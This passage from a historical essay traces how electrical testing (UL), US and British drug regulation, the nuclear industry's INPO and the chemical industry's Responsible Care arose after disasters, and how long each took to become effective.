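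Others wanted the code to have legal force. Morris Mead, who ran Pittsburgh's electrical bureau, didn't want the rules to rest on "Please, will you". Pittsburgh already had ordinances on inspecting all kinds of wiring, and Massachusetts required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. Brophy said that established contractors in Boston did as they were told. The trouble came from cheap operators who hid their work from both the insurers and the city.

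The drafters sent their text to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment. The conference's delegates then voted unanimously to recommend it to their associations, and the National Board of Fire Underwriters published it in 1897 as the *National Electrical Code*.

The code covered how to install equipment rather than how to make it, and it had no legal force until a city or state adopted it. Insurers could enforce it sooner. The 1899 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* had a supplement listing approved fittings, with instructions that electricians use no others. The Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, the mill insurers' group, advised its members to write the code and a list of approved fittings into every contract for electrical work. A manufacturer could still sell a switch that was missing from these lists, but a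 buyer who installed it risked trouble with the insurer.

### How a product earned the label

Merrill incorporated the laboratory as Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901. UL published its first standard in 1903. According to Brady, in *129 Years*, it covered tin-clad fire doors, which are wooden doors encased in sheet metal, rather than electrical equipment. Mill insurers had learned that plain iron doors could warp in a fire and let it through, but manufacturers often built tin-clad doors badly because they lacked proper instructions.

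A laboratory report covered only the samples that the manufacturer had sent in, and the factory could switch to thinner wire or cheaper rubber the following week. In 1906 UL began a label service that combined laboratory tests with factory inspections.

The manufacturer applied and described the product, and UL decided how many samples it needed and in which sizes. Engineers then tested the samples, often under harsh conditions, to find the point at which they failed. In 1916 this took a month on average and ranged from ten days to six months. A council of outside experts, many of them from insurance companies, reviewed the findings. UL also wrote a handbook for each product so that the inspector and the manufacturer worked from the same description. An inspector checked the first batch against the handbook step by step and came back regularly. UL repeated the laboratory tests at least once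 a year.

By the early 1920s, inspectors from Underwriters Laboratories (UL) were working from 68 cities and visiting thousands of factories. Today, an inspector who finds goods that differ from the approved design reports them to UL. The manufacturer must then correct the goods, remove the UL mark, or hold the shipment while UL decides what to do. A manufacturer that refuses can lose the right to use the mark.

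Insurers gave UL's label much of its early authority. According to UL Research Institutes' *UL Enterprise Taps Into Council Expertise to Pursue Safety Mission*, UL's first council resolved at its first meeting, on 8 June 1911, that only rubber-covered wire that had met the label service's requirements was acceptable. UL issued 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month in 1923.

Legal requirements were introduced in stages. By 1950, cities and other authorities all over the United States had adopted the code. In the early 1970s, after Congress had created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), federal rules required new electrical installations in most workplaces to follow the code and use approved equipment. Since 1988, OSHA has formally recognized the private laboratories whose certification it accepts, including UL.

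No general federal law requires household appliances to carry such a label. Retailers and insurers may require one, and some local laws do. In March 2023 New York's city council voted to require that every powered mobility device sold or rented in the city be certified to UL's standards by an accredited laboratory.

### When the tested firm pays

For its first two decades UL depended partly on insurers' money, and by Merrill's account the insurance business had contributed about $250,000. In 1917 UL separated its finances from the National Board's and relied on the fees manufacturers paid for tests.

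The National Board had its own reason to want some distance from UL. C. F. Shallcross, one of its officials, worried about being drawn into "suits and controversies", including disputes over wire, fire hose and acetylene equipment. Merrill objected to press notices that exaggerated how much the insurers were still contributing. Some outsiders already suspected that UL served the National Board's interests.

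Insurers remained involved in UL after the split. A. G. Dugan, a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938, and insurers continued to sit on the councils that reviewed its findings. Insurers therefore had a large say in how UL was run, even though manufacturers paid for the tests.

A manufacturer that pays for a test has leverage over the tester, because it may take its next product elsewhere if this one fails. UL's main defence was that the fee was due whether the product passed or failed. That helps but isn't enough, since steamboat inspectors in 1838 also collected their five dollars whatever they found, and many of them barely looked at the boiler.

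UL had stronger protections than those inspectors did. It worked to written standards, and outsiders reviewed its findings. It also refused to act as a paid consultant to manufacturers whose products had failed, so it could not earn extra by finding faults and then charging for advice on how to fix them. UL had a commercial reason to be strict as well. Manufacturers wanted its label largely because insurers trusted it, and a run of fires in labelled products would have damaged that trust.

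About half of the products submitted around 1916 passed, according to UL's own history. A laboratory that sold approvals would probably have passed more, but many of the products that failed needed only minor changes before a second test, so fewer than half never got approval. The lawsuits are also weak evidence of fairness, because they suggest only that an unfavorable report could cost a manufacturer money, whether or not the report was accurate.

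A proper check for bias would compare the fire records of labelled and unlabelled products of the same type, or send identical samples to a laboratory that takes no money from manufacturers. The mill insurers had such a laboratory in Boston by 1900. They shared its costs, and Atkinson stressed that its experts had "no outside interests" in the products they tested. Insurers may be biased too, because they had much more reason to be strict about anything that could burn down a mill than about a hazard that would never lead to a claim.

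The risk from manufacturers' fees also depends on how many laboratories there are. If insurers accept only one label, a manufacturer that dislikes a verdict can't get an accepted label elsewhere. OSHA's system gives manufacturers a choice of laboratories, which should keep prices down but makes it easier to shop for a lenient one. OSHA therefore has to monitor the laboratories, since lenient ones may attract more business.

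### Thirteen years or ninety

No single disaster prompted the founding of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), so the delay for electrical equipment has no clear starting point. The delay is 13 years if measured from the mill fires of 1881 to UL's first test report in 1894. It is one year if measured from the World's Fair of 1893, but the fair was a business opportunity rather than a disaster.

The working delay has a firmer start, since the fires of 1881 can serve as the first harm. Its length depends on what counts as a working body:

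| Meaning of "working" | Year | Delay from 1881 |
|---|---|---|
| First test report | 1894 | 13 years |
| National wiring code | 1897 | 16 years |
| Label with factory inspections | 1906 | 25 years |
| Federal workplace rules | Early 1970s | About 90 years |

The first report is too early a date to use, because a manufacturer could ignore it and the laboratory had tested few products. The federal rules are too late, because insurers and cities had by then been enforcing the code for decades and most of the country's new wiring already had to meet it. Some legal compulsion also came earlier in the sequence, since Pittsburgh had compulsory wiring inspections by 1896, ten years before UL offered a label.

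The best choice is 1906, when independent testing, written requirements, pressure from insurers and checks on factory output were all in place. The working delay is therefore at least 25 years. It may be longer, because the label also had to cover most of the equipment on sale, and there is no market-share figure for 1906. The twelvefold rise in labels between 1915 and 1923 suggests that coverage was still spreading. However, some of the increase must have come from Americans buying more electrical goods, and UL also labelled non-electrical products. For rubber-covered wire, the council's decision of 1911 gives a more definite date and a delay of 30 years.

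## Medicines

When a bad medicine killed a patient, nobody lost money the way fire insurers did when bad wiring burned down a mill. American doctors set up a private body to check medicines in 1905, and it had some influence. But the checks that could keep a medicine off the market came from Congress, in three laws that each followed a disaster.

| Disaster | Harm | Law | Gap | What the government began to check |
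|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated antitoxin, St. Louis, October–November 1901 | 13 children dead | Biologics Control Act, 1 July 1902 | 8 months | The maker's premises and methods |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937 | About 105 dead | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 25 June 1938 | 8 months | Safety before sale |
| Thalidomide, withdrawn from late November 1961 | Thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe and Australia | Drug Amendments, 10 October 1962 | 10 months | Proof that the drug works |

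### The St. Louis antitoxin

Around 1900, doctors treated diphtheria with an antitoxin made from horse blood, which contained antibodies against the deadly toxin that the bacteria release. St. Louis made its own antitoxin. On 30 September 1901, the city's bacteriologist, Amand Ravold, drew blood from a retired milk-wagon horse named Jim. Two days later the horse fell ill with tetanus and had to be killed, according to an account quoted in US Deadly Events' *Tetanus tainted (horse blood) diphtheria antitoxin, St Louis, MO*. The serum from the 30 September blood was ordered destroyed, but two officials let some of it reach patients.

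In 1901, thirteen children died of tetanus. Soon afterwards, nine children in New Jersey died from contaminated smallpox vaccine. Until then there had been little more than talk of regulating such products, but Congress acted within months of the deaths. President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Biologics Control Act on 1 July 1902, with almost no publicity.

The first rules took effect on 21 August 1903, according to *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002), a centenary brochure from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which now regulates medicines in the United States. Makers of vaccines, serums and antitoxins needed a licence, which they had to renew every year and which the government could suspend or revoke. Inspectors visited their premises, and a qualified scientist had to supervise production. Labels had to carry an expiry date and the licence number.

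Inspecting the premises made sense for products taken from living animals. Each batch came from a different bleeding, so a good sample in June was little evidence that a bottle filled in October was safe. The horse Jim had supplied more than 30 quarts of antitoxin before the fatal batch.

In 1955 more than 260 people caught polio from a licensed vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories, because two batches contained live virus. On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended suspending all polio vaccination until officials had inspected every factory and reviewed the safety tests.

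### The doctors' council and the Act of 1906

The Act of 1902 did not apply to ordinary drugs. In 1905 the American Medical Association (AMA), the doctors' professional body, founded a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to examine what medicines contained and what their makers claimed. The council published a list of the products it accepted, and the association refused advertisements for the others in its journal. This mattered to firms that sold through doctors, but firms that sold directly to the public could ignore the council, and druggists did not have to follow its list.

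A year later Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which banned adulterated and misbranded products. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist behind the act, expected his chemists to test products and explain any violation to the offender, who would then comply. Junod (2018) describes this plan in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, a speech about the 1938 law that replaced the act.

In practice the government had to find a bad product after it went on sale and then prove that it broke the law. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on misbranding did not cover false claims to cure disease. Congress amended the Act the next year to ban such claims, but only if they were both false and fraudulent, so an honest belief in a useless remedy was a defence. The maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold to diabetics, won an acquittal under the amended law, even though a diabetic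 who took it instead of insulin would die.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was an effective new treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The firm's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). A few animal tests, or a search of the medical journals, would have revealed the danger.

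On 11 October the AMA heard from doctors in Tulsa that patients were dying. Its laboratory identified the poison, and the AMA warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths three days later, from a doctor in New York. It then assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to trace the bottles. They checked thousands of order slips and questioned 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after the Texas authorities jailed him.

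The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. If the rest had been as deadly, more than 4,000 people would have died.

Under the Act of 1906, Massengill did not have to test the elixir or get permission to sell it, and selling a poisonous medicine was not in itself illegal. The FDA could seize the bottles only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none, which made it misbranded. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency could not legally have taken it off the shelves. Samuel Massengill, the firm's owner, denied any responsibility for the deaths, and Watkins killed himself.

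### How the deaths changed the bill

A bill to replace the Act of 1906 had been in Congress for more than four years. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft it, recounts its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, though he calls himself "a biased judge". Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, assembled the drafting group in March 1933. Senator Royal Copeland, who later said he hadn't read all of the bill, introduced it on 12 June.

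Almost everyone agreed that the old law needed changing, but they disagreed about three powers. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing the same product in many places at once. They also wanted the Federal Trade Commission, which could do little more than order a firm to stop, to keep control of advertising. That dispute killed the bill for the session in June 1936, when the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the FDA regulate even advertisements that affected health. Apple growers, worried about limits on arsenic and lead in pesticide residues, wanted courts to have more power to overturn the department's rules.

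None of these arguments was about testing new drugs before sale. The drafters had kept to the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations once products were on the market. Cavers thought a broad licensing system would have been politically impossible, and doubted that the science was ready for one. He concedes that the elixir could well have killed people even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills, which would only have given the FDA better grounds for seizing it.

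In response to the deaths, Congress added a safety check that the main bill had lacked. In late 1937 Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs, and Representative Virgil Chapman followed with a fuller version, which went into the main bill. A firm that wanted to sell a new drug now had to send the government evidence that it was safe, and could not sell it if officials objected in time.

Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) uses the 1938 Act to examine the common claim that new regulation follows tragedies. In the usual version, a dramatic event alarms the public and politicians respond with rules. That account competes with capture theory, which holds that industries get the regulation that suits them.

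Cavers's evidence only partly fits the tragedy account. The elixir was in the news, and a bereaved mother wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about her daughter's death. But the press largely ignored the bill, partly because publishers feared losing advertising. Cavers found only one front-page mention of it in the *New York Times* in five years, in a story about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill.

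The deaths seem to have more directly influenced the few people in Congress handling the bill. Both houses asked the agriculture secretary for a report on the elixir. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, the report presented the deaths as avoidable and became the basis for redrafting. The Senate passed Copeland's bill on new drugs without debate in May 1938.

The time the deaths saved is harder to estimate. Ballentine writes that they hastened the Act, but Cavers says there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. The dispute over advertising ended in March 1938, when Congress gave the Trade Commission power over it in a separate law. The apple growers kept fighting until June for their clause on court review. At one point Henry Wallace, the agriculture secretary, wrote that keeping the old law would be better than passing the bill with that clause, although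 the old law had failed to stop the elixir only months before. The conference committee softened the clause, and Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June.

There is strong evidence that the deaths changed what the Act said, but weaker evidence that they changed when it passed. Copeland and Chapman were able to add their clause to a draft that was already pending.

### Thalidomide and proof that a drug works

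Under the Act of 1938, a firm could sell a drug that was safe but did not work. In one case described in a court opinion on FindLaw, the FDA told a company that its studies did not justify its claims for a drug, but had to allow its sale because the law let the agency judge only safety. Companies filed more than 13,000 drug applications between 1938 and 1962, according to OncoZine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation*.

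On 7 December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee began investigating the drug industry. Kefauver was mainly interested in high prices, but the hearings also covered drugs that did not work. He and Senator Philip Hart introduced a bill on 12 April 1961, seven months before the first withdrawals of thalidomide.

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness. Thousands of children whose mothers had taken it in pregnancy were born with severe defects. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, repeatedly asked its American distributor for better evidence of safety. Congress strengthened the law after the disaster, even though the existing law had largely prevented it in the United States.

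In an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and that the FDA could already reject drugs for being unsafe. Kefauver championed a requirement for proof of effectiveness, and thalidomide gave him the chance to pass it.

The remedy didn't match the disaster, but the 1962 amendments also closed a gap that thalidomide had exposed. Under the old law, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected before a deadline, so Kelsey had to keep finding objections. The amendments made companies wait for the agency's approval.

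The new standard was "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the law defined as adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts, including studies in patients. Praise from doctors who had prescribed the drug was not enough. In a controlled study, researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, because many people get better without treatment.

### The drugs already on sale

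The amendments also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938, though Congress gave their manufacturers two years to prepare. In 1964 the FDA asked these manufacturers for information. The industry did not comply, and its trade association sued.

A new commissioner, James Goddard, turned to the National Academy of Sciences in 1966. According to its archive's description, *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council's Division of Medical Sciences*, the academy divided 180 specialists into thirty panels, one or more for each kind of treatment. The panels read the manufacturers' evidence, the FDA's files and the medical literature. Because a drug might work for one condition but not another, they judged each claim on a label separately, which required tens of thousands of decisions.

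The panels delivered their first reports in October 1967 and their last in April 1969, 2,824 in all, covering about 3,700 drugs from 237 companies. These figures come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972), a case brought by public health workers who wanted the FDA to act on the results.

The FDA was much slower. It reviewed each report again before publishing it, then gave makers time to find better evidence: a year for a drug rated "probably effective", six months for "possibly effective" and 30 days for one that lacked substantial evidence. The drugs stayed on sale in the meantime. Even when a maker did not request a hearing by the deadline, the agency often failed to withdraw the drug.

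By February 1972 the FDA had still not evaluated 814 of the reports, or 29 per cent. That August, Judge Bryant ruled that it must release the rest and finish by a deadline set by the court. He also cited the academy's finding that only a quarter of over-the-counter drugs were effective. According to Time's *Clearing Out Old Medicines*, the FDA mostly criticized the drugs on its removal list as ineffective rather than hazardous, especially those that combined several ingredients.

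One of these combinations was Panalba, which the Upjohn company had sold since 1957. It mixed two antibiotics, and one of them, novobiocin, often caused rashes and liver trouble. Thirty experts unanimously judged the combination ineffective. Upjohn answered that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed its Panalba products and that patients had taken more than 750 million doses.

The FDA announced in December 1968 that it intended to take Panalba off the market. Upjohn asked for more time, then sued, and won an injunction that made the agency consider the company's objections before acting. In early 1970 the Sixth Circuit upheld the ban in *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970). The judges reviewed Upjohn's 54 documents, many of them testimonials, and found no adequate controlled study. Upjohn had been selling more than $30 million of the disputed drugs a year, so each month of delay was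 worth about $2.5 million in sales.

The review is not quite finished. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on tablets combining oestrogen and androgen dated 27 May 2026, more than 63 years after the amendments. Five proceedings remain open, including one on amphetamines, and the drugs involved may stay on the market until those proceedings close. The review also had to deal with copies and close relatives of the reviewed drugs, which manufacturers had put on sale without approval. These outnumbered the drugs the academy had examined.

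### Britain's voluntary committee

In Britain, where many mothers had taken thalidomide, the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs in June 1963, about 18 months after the drug was withdrawn. Health ministers appointed its members, mostly medical scientists. The committee began reviewing new drugs in January 1964.

The committee had no power to ban anything, but the drug makers' associations promised that their members would not test a new drug on patients, or sell it, against the committee's advice. This arrangement allowed reviews to begin without waiting for a statute, but it did not bind firms outside the associations. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, and compulsory licensing began in 1971.

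### Why the government took over

Private experts had the skill to judge medicines but no way to enforce their rejection of a drug. The AMA's laboratory identified the poison in the elixir before the FDA had heard of the deaths, and the academy's panels judged the old drugs faster than the agency could act on their findings. FDA historians acknowledge that the agency also took over testing standards that the AMA's council and the publishers of drug handbooks had developed as voluntary ones.

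Electrical laboratories got their power from insurers, who could refuse to cover a building. Medicines had two possible gatekeepers, doctors and druggists, and neither was reliable. A doctor sees too few patients to tell whether a drug works or they would have recovered anyway. Dr. A. S. Calhoun of Mississippi had used sulfanilamide for years before he prescribed the elixir, and six of his patients died. Many druggists sold the elixir without a prescription, so a council that persuaded every doctor would still not have reached some buyers.

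Government regulation also had weaknesses. The FDA could be slow to use its powers, and manufacturers could go to court. But the agency didn't depend on drug makers for money. Congress paid for its reviews until 1992, when it allowed the agency to charge companies fees. The British committee was appointed by the government but relied on a promise from industry, which worked at least while thalidomide was a recent memory.

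### Eight months or several decades

The founding delay was eight months for the Acts of 1902 and 1938, and ten months for the Act of 1962. These are delays in granting new powers rather than in creating new organizations. The FDA traces its origins to the government chemists who enforced the Act of 1906, so it already had laboratories and inspectors by 1938. Britain had to create its committee, and the founding delay there was about 18 months.

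The delays before certification took effect differ far more. For vaccines and antitoxins, 1903 is a reasonable starting date, two years after the St. Louis deaths, because makers then needed a licence that the government could revoke. Officials were still setting standards and issuing first licences in 1907, so a stricter reading might put the delay at six years.

The working date for the safety of new drugs is 1938, but nobody can name the first patient killed by an untested medicine. When the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, called for a new law after the elixir sulfanilamide deaths, he listed earlier deaths from dinitrophenol and cinchophen. Counting from the St. Louis deaths of 1901, the earliest firm date here, the working delay is 37 years, and the true delay is certainly longer.

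We can't measure how long it took for the law to require proof that medicines work, because useless remedies are as old as medicine and give no clear starting date. The delay between the law and its full application is clearer. New drugs had to be proven effective from 1962, but most medicines then on sale predated the requirement, and the FDA was still reviewing them ten years later.

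## Nuclear and chemical plants

The United States already had a government nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. American utilities still set up their own inspection body within about nine months. Chemical companies also chose to police themselves after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, but American firms did not have to admit outside auditors until about twenty years later.

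### The utilities' institute

Faulty equipment, design problems and operators' mistakes contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. According to ENEC's *Three Mile Island*, a summary by the United Arab Emirates' nuclear operator, the small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

The operators did not realize that a safety valve had stuck open. Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant, where a shift supervisor worked out the problem in time. In the blog post *Why is INPO far more effective*, Devanney argues that the accident would have been a non-event if other plants had heard about the one at Davis-Besse.

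Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, two months after the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. They had begun work on INPO months before the commission reported. At a public meeting recorded in NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), INPO chairman William Lee said that utility executives had decided in April and May 1979 that they needed a way to make each other concentrate on safety. He admitted that the industry had wrongly equated safety with obeying the regulations.

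INPO opened well before it was ready to evaluate plants. In March 1980 it had temporary offices, an $11 million budget for the year and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities. Its president, Eugene Wilkinson, who had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine Nautilus, had formed two of six planned inspection teams. Their first visits were pilots because INPO was still working out its methods and standards.

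Lee also told the regulator about a planned insurance scheme. A new industry insurer would cover an owner's cost of buying electricity elsewhere if an accident shut its plant, and INPO would certify which plants were eligible. So the utilities were already arranging a financial penalty for failing inspection when INPO was three months old.

### Grades behind closed doors

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 American reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

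An inspection team had about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other plants just for that inspection. None of these visitors could work for the utility under inspection.

The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site. It watched the operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real startups and shutdowns. It also looked at maintenance, training and how the plant dealt with its mistakes. Writing up and reviewing the findings took another week or two. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to focus on satisfying them.

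INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 per cent got a 1, another 40 to 50 per cent got a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant operating problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Once a year, INPO's president read out every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives in a private room, but INPO did not publish the grades. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately. At a larger dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1, an honor one former nuclear chief compared to winning an Academy Award.

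Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by the industry, also charged lower premiums for sites with better INPO grades. It required plant owners to belong to INPO or show that they had arranged equivalent oversight, and no owner had ever tried the alternative. *Changing Business as Usual* adds that, in practice, NEIL's board would quickly discuss dropping a utility that left INPO.

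INPO has since changed some of these arrangements, according to the chapter it wrote about itself for NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Full reviews by 18 to 25 people now alternate with visits by smaller teams, whose size depends on the plant's performance. NEIL, which in 2010 could only read the ratings at INPO's offices, can now have copies of the evaluation reports. If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO can take the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board, and can finally suspend the utility's membership.

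INPO argues that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if their words might reach the newspapers. That is plausible, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a plant deserved its grade. The one important exception is that when INPO finds a violation of federal rules that the utility has not reported, it must make sure the NRC learns of it.

### Peach Bottom

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Workers were sleeping on the job. According to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, they also played video games and had rubber-band and paper-ball fights. INPO listed 431 shortfalls, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned the company that nothing would improve until its management admitted the need for change.

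The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987, more than two years after those first reports. Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* quotes Pate calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". INPO visited again that October and found little sign that managers were taking responsibility. When the company sent the NRC a restart plan, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

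*Changing Business as Usual* treats this as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had real power. But INPO had been complaining since 1984, and it took a government order to stop the reactors. INPO contributed most after the shutdown, when executives from other utilities could say publicly that the company's leadership was the problem.

Drawing on well over one hundred interviews, the political scientist Rees credits INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) with much of the improvement in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. The industry's figures also show fewer emergency shutdowns and lower radiation exposure than in the 1980s. However, every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the regulator and the utilities changed many other things after 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both INPO and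 the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

### After Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 led nuclear operators elsewhere to copy the American Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). On 15 May 1989, 150 organizations that ran plants in 31 countries signed the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989). World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* reports that the association modelled many of its programmes on INPO's.

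The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) took three years to found and another three to begin inspections. According to WANO, foreign experts carried out its first peer review at the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, a commission of utility executives proposed ways to strengthen the association.

### Bhopal and Responsible Care

The leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical manufacturers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. Their American counterparts adopted it in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), or in October 1989, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000).

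The American firms had a public relations problem as well as a safety problem. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Jennifer Nash compared trade associations' environmental codes across industries and found that associations impose them only where the public already distrusts the industry.

Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to have programmes and specialists, but set no limits on pollution. One code called for continuing reductions in waste but specified no amount, so a company could meet it by using less office paper, as King and Lenox point out.

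Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law often limits how far rival firms can punish one another.

Companies therefore had an incentive to join, benefit from the better reputation that other members had earned, and change very little. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report for an Australian research council, had already identified this free-rider problem as a weakness of Responsible Care.

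Outside checks arrived slowly. In 1996 the American association began offering voluntary reviews of companies' management systems, which did not audit emissions or compliance with the law. In 2002 it announced that certification by independent auditors would become compulsory. The scheme started in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. By 2002 government rules already covered 75 per cent of the activities members had originally volunteered to do, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

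### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox tested whether the programme had worked before outside checks became compulsory. They used the emissions that American factories report to the government each year to follow 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Members of the programme owned roughly a third of the plants.

Because some chemicals are more harmful than others, the researchers weighted each of 246 chemicals by the smallest spill that companies must report as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

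Large plants also pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each branch of the industry and each year, the researchers estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit, using its number of employees as the measure of size:

expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A positive result meant that a plant was dirtier than similar plants. A firm's score was the average of its plants' results, with larger plants weighted more heavily, and its improvement was the yearly fall in that score.

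Firms that joined the programme were larger and better known than those that didn't. They also polluted more for their size and type of business, perhaps because such firms had more to gain from the programme's reputation. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and improved faster after 1990. But members improved no faster than they had before the programme, so the faster progress came from firms outside it.

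The finding that members improved more slowly calls for some caution. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own earlier record, which removes lasting differences between firms, the effect was no longer statistically significant. That comparison can measure the effect of membership only in firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms. The researchers were more confident that the programme had brought no extra improvement than that it had done harm. Their data also contained little information about accidents, although an accident had prompted the programme.

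An industry representative said in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes. King's business school, the Tuck School of Business, later reported in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, King and Lenox's research played a direct role in reforming Responsible Care. The research can't have been the only cause, because King and Lenox noted in 2000 that the programme was already moving towards outside verification.

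### After the auditors arrived

If missing inspections had been the main weakness, members' plants should have done better after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. The study covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on average.

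Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, again found that third-party certification had no statistically significant effect, this time on the number and severity of accidents. They studied 1,136 plants belonging to 566 firms, also from 1996 to 2010. This is weaker evidence than the result for emissions because serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

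The most likely explanation is the auditors' criteria. The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental and safety goals, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass. INPO's teams, by contrast, watched people run the plant.

### Is INPO independent?

The chemical companies' auditors were more independent than INPO's inspectors, but a bad report from them had milder consequences.

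| | INPO | Responsible Care from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the scheme | A body governed by utility chief executives | The chemical trade association |
| Who inspects | INPO staff and employees of other utilities | Accredited auditing firms |
| What they check | How well the plant runs | Whether the company has a management system |
| Cost of a bad result | Pressure from other executives, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | Possible loss of membership |
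| Who takes part | Every US nuclear operator | Members of the association |

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its evaluations as independent. No single utility owns it, and the visiting inspectors on its teams never come from the utility they are inspecting. But the utilities fund INPO through dues, and their chief executives fill its board, approve the dues and elect its president. Its council of outsiders has only an advisory role.

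INPO can count as a certification body if independence from each individual firm is enough, as with Germany's boiler associations. It was founded about nine months after Three Mile Island. The safest date for when it began working effectively is 1988, nine years after the accident, when the Peach Bottom case showed that executives could lose their jobs for defying INPO. An earlier date is defensible, since INPO was inspecting plants well before then, but Philadelphia Electric had been able to ignore it for more than two years.

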